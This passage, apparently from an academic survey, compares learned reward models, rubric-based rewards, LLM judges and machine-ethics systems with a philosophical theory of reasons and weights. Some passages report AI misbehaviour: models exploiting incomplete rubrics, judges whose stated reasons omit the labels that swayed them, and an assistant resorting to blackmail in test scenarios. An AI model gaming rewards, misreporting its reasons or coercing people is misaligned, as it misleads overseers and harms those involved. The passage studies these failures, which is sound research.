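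FLEX uses language to decide which features count, but not to set their weights. So if someone says "Stay even further away from the laptop", it ignores what "even further" implies about the feature's weight. It also doesn't learn a rule for when a feature is salient. If Nadia told the robot that the laptop doesn't matter for an empty cup, FLEX could remove the feature, but nothing in the list of features would restore it when the next cup is full.

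### Importance that depends on the situation

Bower and Balzano's model includes a salience rule, which selects the features on which two items differ most. But the designer chooses this rule, and the data determine only the weights and the number of features selected.

Bower and Balzano trained the model on 5,150 comparisons of legislative districts, then tested it on seven sets of rankings in which people had ordered several districts at once. In six of the seven sets, the model's rankings were closer to people's own than those of an ordinary weighted sum. In the best case, the average correlation rose from 0.06 to 0.42. Ranking many districts differs from comparing two, so this is some evidence that weights learned in one context can be useful in another. But the model predicted comparisons of shoes no better than the weighted sum did.

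Other methods let features of the surroundings determine what matters. *Contextual Reliability* (2023) discusses a self-driving car for which the relevance of the next lane's speed depends on whether there is a pedestrian crossing. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, describe that approach as a binary switch, and replace it with something more gradual. In their example, a robot should ignore its distance from a cold stove, keep some distance from a warm one, and stay further away from a hot one. The reward is

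R(s) = Σ w_k φ′_k(s),

where φ′_k(s) is a "calibrated" version of feature k, which takes the rest of the state into account. The method learns each φ′_k from questions about that feature alone, and then learns the weights from ordinary comparisons.

In simulations, the method needed a tenth as many ordinary comparisons as the alternatives to learn a new set of weights equally well. The alternatives learned a shared representation from several tasks and had the same number of preparatory queries as the new method, 100 when one feature depended on context and 300 when three did. In the one-feature case, the new method also had the advantage of being given the feature that depended on context. Its lead was smaller in the three-feature case.

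The tests used ten new sets of weights, but the stove temperatures and cup contents came from the same range as in training. They therefore show that the calibrated features are useful for new preferences, but not that they work in new kinds of context. The method also had trouble learning that a feature was completely irrelevant, for example when the stove was off or the cup was empty. A binary mask can represent these cases exactly, but it can't make a warm stove matter less than a hot one. That would require changing a weight, which Dietrich and List's theory doesn't allow.

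Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also asked 12 people to teach the robot how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person. Six wanted roughly the same thing, and the other six described five different variations. A salience function learned from one group of people may therefore be wrong for many others.

None of these methods implements Dietrich and List's theory. Basu and colleagues, Bower and Balzano, Peng and colleagues, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, and Hwang and colleagues don't cite the theory. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' method comes closest because it separates stable preferences from the changing importance of features, but they take this idea from cognitive science.

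A direct test would compare three models in contexts that were not in the training data: a masked reward, a single weighted sum, and separate weights for each context. For Nadia, we could learn the weights from her demonstrations with cups, then test whether the laptop matters when she carries soup. If it does, and distance is still salient, she should usually accept a detour of less than 3 metres to avoid one second over the laptop. If she regularly accepted an extra 5 metres to avoid that second, the soup would have changed the weights as well as the salience.

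## Do reward models for language models already represent reasons?

A standard reward model gives each answer a single score without the reasons behind it. Since 2024, researchers have built reward models that score several attributes, check written criteria, or write out an argument before judging. Others have tried to extract the considerations behind comparisons people have already made. These designs each capture part of a reasons structure, but the reasons they list do not always determine the verdict.

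### Attributes with weights that depend on the prompt

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, introduced ArmoRM, which scores each answer on 19 attributes, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second, much smaller network reads only the prompt and gives each attribute a weight. No weight can be negative, and the weights always add up to 1. The overall score is

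R(x, y) = Σ g_i(x) r_i(x, y) over all attributes i,

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, r_i is the score on attribute i and g_i is its weight. The researchers first fitted the attribute scores to ratings from eight datasets, and then fitted the weights to ordinary comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula. They let the weights vary because safety should count for a lot when a prompt could easily lead to a dangerous answer, but for little when someone wants help with a maths problem.

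ArmoRM's weights depend on the context and not on the answer, as the invariance constraint requires of salience, but ArmoRM has no separate salience function. Suppose a model of this kind gave kindness and brevity weights of 0.5 each for a question about trains, but 0.8 and 0.2 when the grieving user writes about the death. A reasons structure with equal weights would allow only three pairs of weights, scaled to add up to 1: 0.5 and 0.5 when both properties are salient, and 1 and 0 or 0 and 1 when only one is. ArmoRM is therefore closer to a model with separate weights for each context. It also can't give every property zero weight, so it can't represent someone like Coco, who was indifferent between all the fruits until he smelled chocolate.

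Most of the attribute scores rose with verbosity. The researchers corrected for this by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others, choosing each multiple so that the corrected score no longer correlated with verbosity in a reference dataset. Suppose the multiple for helpfulness is 0.5. A long answer that scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.6 for verbosity ends up with 0.5, and a short one that scores 0.7 and 0.2 ends up with 0.6, so the short one now ranks higher. The correction reflects the designers' decision that length should not count as a reason. The need for it also shows that a score called "helpfulness" can partly measure something else.

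ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. The single-score model it started from scored 83.6. ArmoRM gained 11.7 points on difficult chat and 10.9 on reasoning, but lost 2.5 on ordinary chat. It also had more detailed training data, so the separate attributes may not explain the whole gain.

*reward-lens* (2026) measures the point in a reward model's layers by which half of the final score difference between two answers has appeared. In a single-score model, this point was consistently about 90% of the way through the layers, while in ArmoRM it came earlier and varied much more between pairs of answers. The paper attributes this to ArmoRM's design, but the timing doesn't show whether the attributes measure what their names suggest.

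*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder instead of a list of attributes chosen in advance. This is a network that redescribes a model's internal state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. GPT-4o then describes what the texts that activate a feature have in common. One feature, for example, responds to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect. This method could find reasons that no designer would have thought to list, although the descriptions are a language model's interpretations.

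For any given prompt, ArmoRM still adds up weighted scores. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) proves that assuming a weighted sum when people don't use one can distort both the ranking of the options and the apparent importance of each criterion. It also presents an algorithm that can learn any preference for which a higher score on one criterion never makes an option worse overall. This condition is much more general than a weighted sum, but it excludes the preference of the dinner guest who likes red wine with meat and dislikes it with fish.

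### Rubrics as rewards

Attributes such as "correctness" are too general for many questions. A doctor who grades an answer about the dose of a drug looks for particular facts. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, therefore give each prompt its own list of criteria, or rubric. A language model writes the list with the help of a reference answer, and labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A second language model, the judge, checks whether an answer meets each criterion. The reward is

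r(x, y) = Σ w_j c_j(x, y) / Σ w_j over all criteria j,

where c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. The weight w_j is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

One of their prompts describes a 65-kilogram man whose blood is dangerously acidic and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The table shows the rubric applied to two invented answers, a short one that recommends 150 mEq without explanation and a long one that works through the formula and recommends all 780.

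| Criterion | Weight | Short, safe answer | Long, dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's data accurately | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Avoids giving the full dose without mentioning the risk | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
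| Total out of 5.3 | | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Reward | | 0.36 | 0.45 |

The dangerous answer gets the higher reward. The criterion about the calculation steps also requires the adjusted dose, so a strict judge would withhold those 0.7 points, and its reward would drop to 0.32. The ranking therefore depends on how the judge reads one criterion. A rubric with additive weights lets enough minor merits outweigh a serious fault, just as the robot could trade a small risk of hurting someone for speed.

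In a reasons model, the list of criteria would correspond to the salience function and the weights to the weighing relation. But each prompt has its own list and labels, so the same consideration could be essential for one prompt and optional for the next, and no single weighing relation applies across prompts. The criteria also come from a language model and a reference answer rather than from anyone's choices, so they are closer to normative reasons than to motivating ones.

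Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. Their most successful version showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single score from 1 to 10, instead of using the formula. This version did better than training on scores from a judge without a rubric. It improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Using the same general criteria for every prompt worked less well.

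A further experiment separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer.

| Source of the reward | Score on 1,000 HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|
| judge alone | 23.9% |
| judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| judge with a rubric written without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| judge with a rubric written from the reference answer | 35.9% |
| judge with a rubric written by people | 34.8% |

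The reference answer and the rubric each add about 8 points alone, and 12 together. In another test, keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%, but removing the labels that marked criteria as essential raised it to 38.8%. The choice of criteria therefore seems to have mattered more than the stated weights, perhaps because the judge could identify the important criteria without labels.

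A rubric can also leave something out. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), language models in training may exploit incomplete rubrics or mistakes by the judge, so a higher rubric score doesn't always mean a better answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a partial safeguard in which researchers combined rubrics for open-ended questions with automatic checks for questions that have a definite answer. Using both worked better than using either alone.

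### Judges that write an argument first

RM-R1 (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a reward model that writes its own rubric. It reads a prompt and two answers and classifies the task as chat or reasoning. For chat, it lists criteria, weights and justifies them, compares the answers, then gives a verdict. For maths and code, it first solves the problem itself. For a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, it gave accuracy 40% of the weight, comprehensiveness 30%, clarity 20% and helpfulness 10%. It then rejected the answer that included symptoms it classed as atypical, such as vision loss.

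This looks more like a reasons structure than ArmoRM does, because RM-R1 lists both the considerations that count and their weights. But it generates new weights for every comparison with both answers already in its input, so it could fit the weights to a verdict. Its verdict also doesn't have to follow the weights. If one answer were more accurate and the other were better on the remaining three criteria, the percentages would favour the second answer by 60 to 40, but RM-R1 could still choose the first.

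The training does little to prevent this. RM-R1 first learns to imitate arguments that stronger models had to write in favor of the answer labeled as better in the data. Reinforcement learning then gives it a reward of 1 when its verdict matches the label and −1 when it doesn't, regardless of what it wrote before the verdict.

The best version of RM-R1 averaged 81.5 on three benchmarks, compared with 78.8 for the best single-score model and 74.2 for ArmoRM. The rubrics contributed little to its performance, at least on RewardBench, where reinforcement learning alone raised the original model's score from 85.8 to 89.5. Asking the model for rubrics added 0.6 points, separating chat from reasoning tasks added 0.7, and learning from the stronger models' arguments added another 0.6.

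*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) tests more directly whether writing an argument helps. Its models use the same criteria for every prompt, including accuracy, helpfulness and harmlessness. The paper compares them with judges trained on the same data that gave their verdict immediately. The table shows RewardBench scores for the larger models.

| Category | Verdict only | Argument first |
|---|---|---|
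| Chat | 96.1 | 94.7 |
| Difficult chat | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| Safety | 89.5 | 90.7 |
| Reasoning | 90.9 | 98.3 |
| Overall | 90.4 | 91.2 |

Writing an argument helped a lot with reasoning but not with chat, where it made the larger model worse. Chat depends more on weighing competing considerations, which suggests that the main benefit of writing an argument is working out the correct answer. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) reports a similar division. Reward models that only output a score did better overall, but most of them scored only around 70% on mathematical reasoning, where models that write text did better.

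The reward model in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) gives a verdict with its first token (roughly, its first word) and writes an argument only when its confidence in that verdict is too low. This saves computation but leaves no written reasons to inspect when confidence is high.

### Preference data with reasons attached

Developers can also add explanations to the comparisons from which a model learns. In *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales* (2024), a language model wrote an explanation for each recorded choice. Models trained with these explanations needed less data, were less prone to being long-winded and made fewer things up. But the explanations are guesses about why someone else made a choice. If a person preferred the answer about Cyril Ramaphosa because it was cautious, the language model might write that they preferred it because it was correct.

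Some datasets include explanations by the people who made the comparisons. One is HelpSteer3, which contains expert judgements of answers to questions on coding, science and other subjects. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* uses these explanations to train judge models. A judge gets a reward for the right verdict and a bonus if its main criticisms are similar enough to the expert's. Both models trained this way chose the right answer more often than versions trained on verdicts alone. Because few datasets include human explanations, the researchers also trained a model to predict the bonus where there are none.

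A person's explanation of one choice may be of little use in predicting their other choices. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) tests several ways to predict which AI responses people will choose. A model that gave the features of a response the same weights for everyone scored 65.59, and one whose weights could vary with the reasons each person reported scored 65.54. The reported reasons therefore did not help in estimating how weights differ between people, though they may still help to explain a particular comparison.

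### Extracting principles from past comparisons

Most existing comparisons come without an explanation. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) tries to recover one by looking for a short list of principles, or "constitution", from which a language model could reconstruct the recorded choices. A language model first proposes principles that might explain the choices. The method then groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, tests these against the data and discards those that do badly. It scores the final list by agreement, the percentage of comparisons in which a language model following the principles makes the same choice as the person.

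The principles identify considerations that might be salient, but they don't need to include weights. If two principles conflict, the verdict depends on how the language model applying them weighs one against the other, so a different model might reach a different verdict from the same constitution.

High agreement also doesn't establish that the principles are the person's reasons. The grieving user's choices, for example, fit "choose the kinder reply" and "choose the longer reply" equally well. The principles can still be useful as hypotheses, because a person can read them and think of a comparison that would tell them apart.

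Movva, Milli and colleagues also look for readable descriptions of preference data in *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025). *From Weights to Words* (2026) is about describing a preference model's inferences in ordinary language and editing them in that form. A user who saw "prefers long replies" could then correct it to "prefers kind replies", although this depends on people knowing their own reasons.

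### Do the stated reasons decide the verdict?

These designs differ in how closely the verdict is tied to the stated considerations.

| Design | Source of the considerations | Source of the weights | Does the verdict follow by arithmetic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | a fixed list of attributes | a network that reads the prompt | yes |
| rubric with the formula | a language model, for each prompt | four labels with fixed weights | yes |
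| rubric with a single score | a language model, for each prompt | the judge | no |
| RM-R1, for chat | the judge, for each comparison | the judge | no |
| Inverse Constitutional AI | a language model, from past choices | the language model that applies them | no |

When a verdict is calculated from listed scores, we know that those scores produced it, but each score may not measure the right thing, as ArmoRM's verbosity problem showed. When the verdict isn't calculated this way, we have to test whether the stated reasons affected it.

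One approach is to compare a judge's reasons with those of people who reached the same verdict, since a judge choosing between two answers can be right half the time by guessing. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* gives an example with two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. A human expert rejected one for its historical errors. The judge rejected the same answer, but wrote that both were factually correct and that the other was better organised. Such mismatches occurred in 26% of correct verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% by a small version of RM-R1. They were very rare in maths, where it is hard to reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

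Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, used HelpSteer3 to make a more detailed comparison. They split each expert's explanation into separate points, asked 19 language models for a verdict and five reasons, and calculated the proportion of the expert's points that appeared among each model's reasons. The best models matched only about 40%. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the right answer about equally often, but o3-mini matched almost 50% fewer of the experts' points.

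In one comparison, the user wanted advertisements for an app called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The expert noted that the first set never named the app, exceeded the limit and used hashtags, while the second left out the idea of playing in advance. Both o3 and o3-mini correctly chose the second set. In its reasons, o3 covered three of the expert's four points, while o3-mini covered none and instead praised the emojis and the heading that described the advertisements as under 100 characters.

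These results show that judges often give different reasons from people, but not that the judges' verdicts were caused by something other than the reasons they gave. o3-mini may have chosen the second set for its emojis, in which case its explanation was accurate but its reason was poor. The experts' explanations may also be incomplete, since people don't always know what influenced them.

We can test whether a judge's explanation leaves out something that influenced its verdict by changing one property and seeing whether both the verdict and the explanation change. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) did this with six language models, most of them from 2024 or early 2025, by attaching made-up labels to pairs of answers, for example dating one to 1950 and the other to 2025, and then swapping the labels. On factual questions, the swap moved GPT-4o's choices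 towards the answer with the newer label by 30 percentage points, but none of its explanations mentioned the dates. Claude 3 Haiku's choices between pieces of creative writing moved by 71 points, and its explanations never mentioned the dates either. Qwen3-235B mentioned them in 57% of its explanations on factual questions, but in only 5% on creative writing, where its choices still moved by 29 points.

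This closely resembles Dietrich and List's test for revealed salience. By that test, the date was salient for these judges, but most left it out of their reasons. But the experiment asked for a brief reason with the verdict, and judges that write a long argument first might do better. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which changing an irrelevant label should alter neither the verdict nor the explanation.

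Other studies test whether the written reasoning contributes to the answer at all, although they use general tasks rather than comparisons of answers. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) examines individual reasoning steps in 16 models and finds that in most of them the steps contribute little to the answer. In OpenAI's o4-mini, however, between 74% and 88% of steps were necessary for the answer on five of six tasks. On the sixth, a set of medical questions, only 24% were. The paper credits reinforcement learning for the better results, but *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) shows that rewarding only correct answers can improve accuracy without making the reasoning matter more. RM-R1 and the Reward Reasoning Models are trained with this kind of reward.

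For RM-R1, an experimenter could also edit the rubric before the model compares the answers. If the experimenter cut the weight on accuracy from 40% to 10% and raised the weight on clarity from 20% to 50%, a clear but inaccurate answer should win more often. If the verdicts stayed the same, the stated weights would not be affecting them.

### Training on reasons as well as verdicts

Training on verdicts alone can make a judge's reasons worse. After Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a judge this way, it matched 21% of the experts' points, down from 25%. Its reasons also became less specific, with the share that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rising from 18% to 62%.

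The researchers then multiplied the reward for the verdict by a score for matching the expert's points, so the judge received no reward for a correct verdict with none of the right reasons. The proportion of points matched rose to 37%, and one-sided praise almost disappeared. The judge's average accuracy on two benchmarks was 84.6%, compared with 80.3% after training on verdicts alone. On creative writing, which had different annotators, it matched 25% of their points, compared with 24% before any training, so the ability to identify people's reasons mostly failed to carry over to a new subject.

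Rewarding only the reasons led the judge to give verdicts that contradicted them. A model can therefore learn to produce good reasons without basing its decisions on them. Multiplying the reward for the reason by the reward for the verdict makes the judge produce both a good reason and a correct verdict, but doesn't ensure that the reason leads to the verdict.

Explanations also seem to help when developers train the assistant itself rather than a reward model. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal by unethical means, such as blackmail. Before further training, it behaved badly 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar situations reduced this only to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about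 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, produced the same improvement, and the model trained on them also did best on a broader test of misconduct. In both cases, the assistant gave its reasons in its reply to the user, not in hidden reasoning. The examples with reasons may have been better in other ways, and the experiment doesn't show that the trained model acts on the reasons it gives. But it does suggest that explanations can influence behaviour in situations unlike those in the training data, where examples of good conduct alone had much less effect.

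## Can a system learn moral reasons from cases and corrections?

Researchers in machine ethics, who try to build agents that act in morally acceptable ways, have designed systems that learn normative reasons. People teach these systems by giving verdicts on cases or by telling them what they should have done and why.

### A promise and a piece of cake

Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024), in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, represent a moral decision as a graph. The graph contains the options and the reasons for and against them, and each reason has a default weight. It can also contain facts that aren't reasons but change how much a reason weighs. An *amplifier* raises a reason's weight, an *attenuator* lowers it, and an *undercutter* reduces it to zero. This is a moderate kind of holism, because a reason's weight can vary, but only if some other fact in the graph changes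 it.

In their example, a man has promised his mother that he would eat a piece of cake. His hungry niece is sitting next to him, and earlier that day she stole a toy from another child. His only options are to eat the cake or give it to her.

| Reason | Counts | Default weight |
|---|---|---|
| He promised to eat the cake | for eating it | 2 |
| He would enjoy it | for eating it | 2 |
| His niece is hungry | for giving it to her | 3 |
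| She would enjoy it | for giving it to her | 2 |
| She stole a toy | against giving it to her | 3 |

The reasons for eating the cake add up to 4. The reasons for giving it away add up to 5, but the theft takes off 3, which leaves 2. An option is permissible if no other option has a higher total, and required if it is the only permissible one. So he is required to eat the cake.

Then his mother notices his niece's hungry look and releases him from the promise, and he learns that his niece sincerely regrets the theft. The release is an undercutter, so the promise no longer has any weight and the total for eating falls to 2. The regret is an attenuator with a weight of 2, so it lowers the weight of the theft from 3 to 1 and the total for giving rises to 4. He now has to give her the cake. With only one of these facts, the totals would tie, at 2 for the release or 4 for the regret, and either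 option would be permissible.

Alcaraz and colleagues try four ways of combining weights. Subtraction is one, and the other three divide the reason's weight, in this case by 1 plus the attenuator's weight. Division gives the same result here, because 3 / (1 + 2) is also 1. But if the regret had a weight of 3, subtraction would reduce the theft's weight to 0, while division would reduce it to 0.75.

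Dietrich and List's weighing relation could produce the same verdicts by ranking the 128 possible combinations of these seven facts. The graph needs only seven weights, provided someone has already worked out which facts affect which others.

### Estimating the weights

Suppose experts have drawn such a graph and given verdicts on a set of cases, each with some of the facts present and others absent. Alcaraz and colleagues use a *genetic algorithm*, a search method that imitates natural selection, to find weights that reproduce the verdicts.

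The algorithm starts with ten lists of weights, with every weight set to 2.5. It scores each list by the number of cases for which the list gives exactly the right set of permissible options. Lists with higher scores are more likely to survive. The algorithm replaces 40% of the lists with new ones, which it makes by cutting two lists at the same point and swapping the ends. It then changes one weight in each new list to a random number between 0 and 5. After 100 rounds, it returns the best list.

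Alcaraz and colleagues tested the method on artificial data. A program generated a random graph with five options, assigned the weights, and calculated the permissible options in 500 cases. The algorithm received the graph and the verdicts on 200 of these cases, then predicted the verdicts on the other 300. It was right about 90% of the time when the graph had 50 considerations, and well over 80% of the time when it had 100.

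The next table shows the results for 50 considerations. In the last column, each training case had a 40% chance of getting a random verdict instead of the correct one.

| How weights combine | All weights equal (%) | Learned weights (%) | Learned from noisy verdicts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| adding and subtracting | 62.0 | 90.3 | 90.6 |
| multiplying and dividing | 69.1 | 92.1 | 92.6 |
| first mixed rule | 72.6 | 94.7 | 94.7 |
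| second mixed rule | 72.5 | 94.6 | 94.2 |

Guessing one of the five options would be right at most a fifth of the time. With every weight equal, the graph alone was right in 62% to 73% of cases, and learning the weights added 22 to 28 points. So most of the accuracy came from the graph, which the algorithm doesn't learn.

The algorithm's resistance to noise is impressive but may not carry over to human verdicts. Random errors don't favour any particular weights, so they mostly cancel out. If experts shared a bias, such as always excusing broken promises, their errors wouldn't cancel out and the algorithm would learn the bias.

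The tests also measured only the algorithm's verdicts, not whether it recovered the original weights, which was often impossible. If weights combine by addition and subtraction, doubling all of them changes no verdict, and an undercutter has the same effect at any weight above zero.

Alcaraz and colleagues compare their method with GenEth, an earlier system by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson. GenEth describes each action by how far it promotes or violates each ethically relevant feature, usually on a scale from −2 to 2, and derives general principles from experts' verdicts. It can express these principles in a logical language, which a list of weights doesn't do. But someone must first remove any contradictions from the verdicts.

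### Reasons as default rules

The philosopher John Horty models reasons as *default rules*, such as "if someone is drowning, rescue them", which apply unless something overrides them. Some rules take priority over others, but none has a numerical weight.

Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, use Horty's account to design a simulated robot that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. People wander around and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown after a while unless the robot pulls them out. If the robot walks into someone on the bridge, it pushes them in. It should therefore learn two rules:

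- If someone is on the bridge, wait.
- If someone is drowning, rescue them.

Usually the robot can follow both rules. But if someone on the bridge is blocking the way to a drowning person, no next step is compatible with both.

To work out what the robot should do, Horty's method goes through each set of rules the robot might act on and checks which rules would be *binding* given that set. A rule is binding if the facts trigger it, its conclusion doesn't contradict the rules in the set, and no triggered rule with a higher priority contradicts it. A set is *proper*, meaning reasonable to act on, if it contains exactly the rules that are binding given that set.

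| Rules the robot might act on | Binding if neither has priority | Binding if rescue has priority |
|---|---|---|
| none | both | rescue |
| wait | wait | none |
| rescue | rescue | rescue |
| both | none | none |

If neither rule has priority, the robot can reasonably act on either, and it picks at random. If rescue has priority, only the set with the rescue rule matches its own binding rules, so the robot goes to the rescue.

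When reasons have weights, several weak ones can add up. The niece's hunger and her enjoyment of the cake could together outweigh a reason that neither could outweigh alone. When default rules are ranked by priority, the highest-ranked rule decides, however many lower-ranked ones oppose it, as in the checklist Alice used to choose a house. Alcaraz and colleagues see this as a weakness of Horty's account, but it also prevents the problem with the medical rubric, where several minor merits outweighed a dangerous dose.

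### Learning from a judge

The robot begins with no rules. Suppose it carries on with a delivery while someone is drowning. A *moral judge* (a person or a program) then tells it that it had an obligation to rescue the person because they were drowning. The robot adds this as a rule. It learns to wait at the bridge in the same way.

When the robot first faces the dilemma, it has both rules but no priority between them. Suppose it waits. The judge repeats that it should have rescued the person because they were drowning. The robot already has this rule, so it only needs to rank the rule above the one it acted on. From then on, it chooses the rescue whenever the two rules conflict.

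This avoids much of the guesswork in learning from choices, because the judge names the reason. The grieving user's choices, by contrast, didn't show whether kindness or brevity mattered. Judges don't need to know what really influenced them, because the robot is learning normative reasons, not motivating ones.

However, one correction can teach the robot more than the judge intended. The robot ranks the rule from the correction above every rule it was acting on at the time. If it was also keeping its distance from a child on the shore, it would rank rescues above that too, although the judge never compared the two. Contradictory corrections could also make the robot rank each of two rules above the other, a problem Baum and colleagues leave for later work.

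### What happened on the bridge

Dargasz (2025) built this robot and tested it in simulation for a master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. It has separate neural networks for making deliveries, rescuing people and predicting which steps would push someone off the bridge. When the robot has to rescue someone, the rescue network takes over. When the robot only has to avoid pushing people, it continues the delivery but can't take any step that seems too risky.

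The first tests took place on a 7-by-7 grid. The judge was a program that already contained both rules and the priority of rescue, and the simulation signaled to the robot whether anyone was on the bridge or in the water. After 100 rounds with feedback, the robot had learned both rules and the priority.

Dargasz compared it with an agent that learned from a single score combining deliveries, rescues and a penalty for pushing people. The weight on the moral part of the score was high enough to guarantee that the best policy put morality first.

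| Over 1,000 runs | Reason-based robot | Single-score agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries completed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Runs with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Runs with a successful rescue | 631 | 874 |
| Runs in which the agent pushed someone off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

The reason-based robot pushed someone in all 44 runs in which it detected a conflict between its rules and in no others, as the judge had taught it. But it didn't need to push anyone. The other agent had learned that it could wait a moment for the person on the bridge to move and still reach the drowning person in time. It had also learned where people fell in, and waited there. The reason-based robot made fewer rescues because it often finished its delivery before anyone fell.

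Dargasz defends the priority on the grounds that the judge didn't know how long people could stay afloat or how likely a collision was to push someone into the water, so going straight to the rescue is arguably reasonable. Dargasz also sees an advantage in a priority that doesn't change when a probability shifts slightly. In a further test, every run started in the dilemma, collisions pushed people into the water half the time, and anyone in the water had a fixed chance of drowning at each step.

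| Chance of drowning at each step | Successful rescues in 1,000 runs | Pushes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 761 | 456 |
| 11% | 719 | 458 |
| 30% | 413 | 450 |

It seems right that the robot didn't change its priority between the first two rows. But in the last row it still pushed people in almost half the runs, even though the rescue now failed more often than it succeeded. Dargasz acknowledges that ignoring consequences in this way is a serious limitation.

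One of Dargasz's suggestions is to use three rules, in order of priority: to rescue people before they drown, not to push anyone, and to rescue people as quickly as possible. The robot could then wait at the bridge when there was time, and would still hurry when nobody was in the way. But it would have to estimate how much time there was, so its moral reasoning would again depend on predicted outcomes.

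Dargasz also found that the robot could learn the right reason without learning how the judge expected it to act on that reason. The judge expected it to stay off the bridge while anyone was there, but the robot had learned only not to knock people off. With several people in the water, the judge expected it to save whoever fell in first, but it went to the nearest. The robot ignored the judge's corrections in these cases because its rules already agreed with the judge's, and it had learned the behaviours themselves from rewards that Dargasz designed separately.

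Separating the networks made the robot easier to adapt. When Dargasz moved the place where people fell in from the shore to a bridge, both agents kept going to the wrong place. The reason-based robot needed only a new rescue network, while the other agent needed a newly calculated weight and complete retraining. But in other cases, the networks depended on each other. After someone moved from one bridge to the other and blocked it, the robot needed new networks for both avoiding pushes and finding a route.

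The largest test used a 9-by-9 grid with three bridges and four people. The robot completed all 1,000 deliveries and earned 568 rewards for rescues in the 577 runs where someone was in the water. Dargasz couldn't compare it with the single-score agent on this grid because calculating that agent's weight took longer than the two-hour limit.

### Rules with variables

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, extend this approach to other AI agents, including language models. In their architecture, GRACE, a separate moral module stores the rules and works out which types of action are permissible. Its rules contain variables, so a single rule can cover many situations. Their example is an imaginary therapy assistant that begins with two rules:

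- If X is private information, protect X.
- If the patient has expressed a wish X, follow X.

The second rule has priority. A patient then writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The module classifies the patient's location as private, so the assistant has to protect it. No other rule applies, so the assistant does nothing. A *moral advisor*, who has the same role as the judge on the bridge, responds that the assistant should have reported the danger because the harm was foreseeable. The module adds a third rule, "if harm X is foreseeable, report X", and ranks it above the privacy rule.

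The new rule applies to any foreseeable harm, not just to this patient's plan. But the correction doesn't settle every conflict with other rules. Suppose the next message also asks the assistant not to intervene. The rule about wishes now applies too, and the module has no ranking of the two rules, so it permits either reporting the danger or respecting the patient's wish and leaves the choice to the language model. An advisor would have to anticipate this conflict or correct the assistant after it made the wrong choice.

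Even a complete ranking of the rules would leave some conflicts unresolved. If a patient expresses two incompatible wishes, both fall under the same rule, so the ranking cannot determine which wish to follow.

Jahn and colleagues say little about how the module would recognise that a message describes foreseeable harm. Recognising this may be harder than applying the rule, since people often hint at harmful plans without stating them. The researchers mention two prototypes, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, but report no measurements.

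### Justifying and requiring weight

The philosopher Chris Tucker argues that reasons can have two kinds of weight. *Justifying weight* helps make an option permissible, while *requiring weight* helps make the alternatives impermissible. *Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) formalises his theory and applies it to Kamm's case of the burning building, in which you can stand by, get burned saving a child, or keep your promise to meet a friend at a café.

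Many people would say that you may save the child but don't have to, because the burns would be so severe. You may also go to the café, but you may not simply stand by, since you could keep your promise without getting burned. Tucker reaches these verdicts by comparing the options in pairs. An option is permissible against an alternative if its justifying weight is at least as great as the alternative's requiring weight.

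| Option | Alternative | Justifying weight of the option | Requiring weight of the alternative | Permissible against it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| café | standing by | 25 | 0 | yes |
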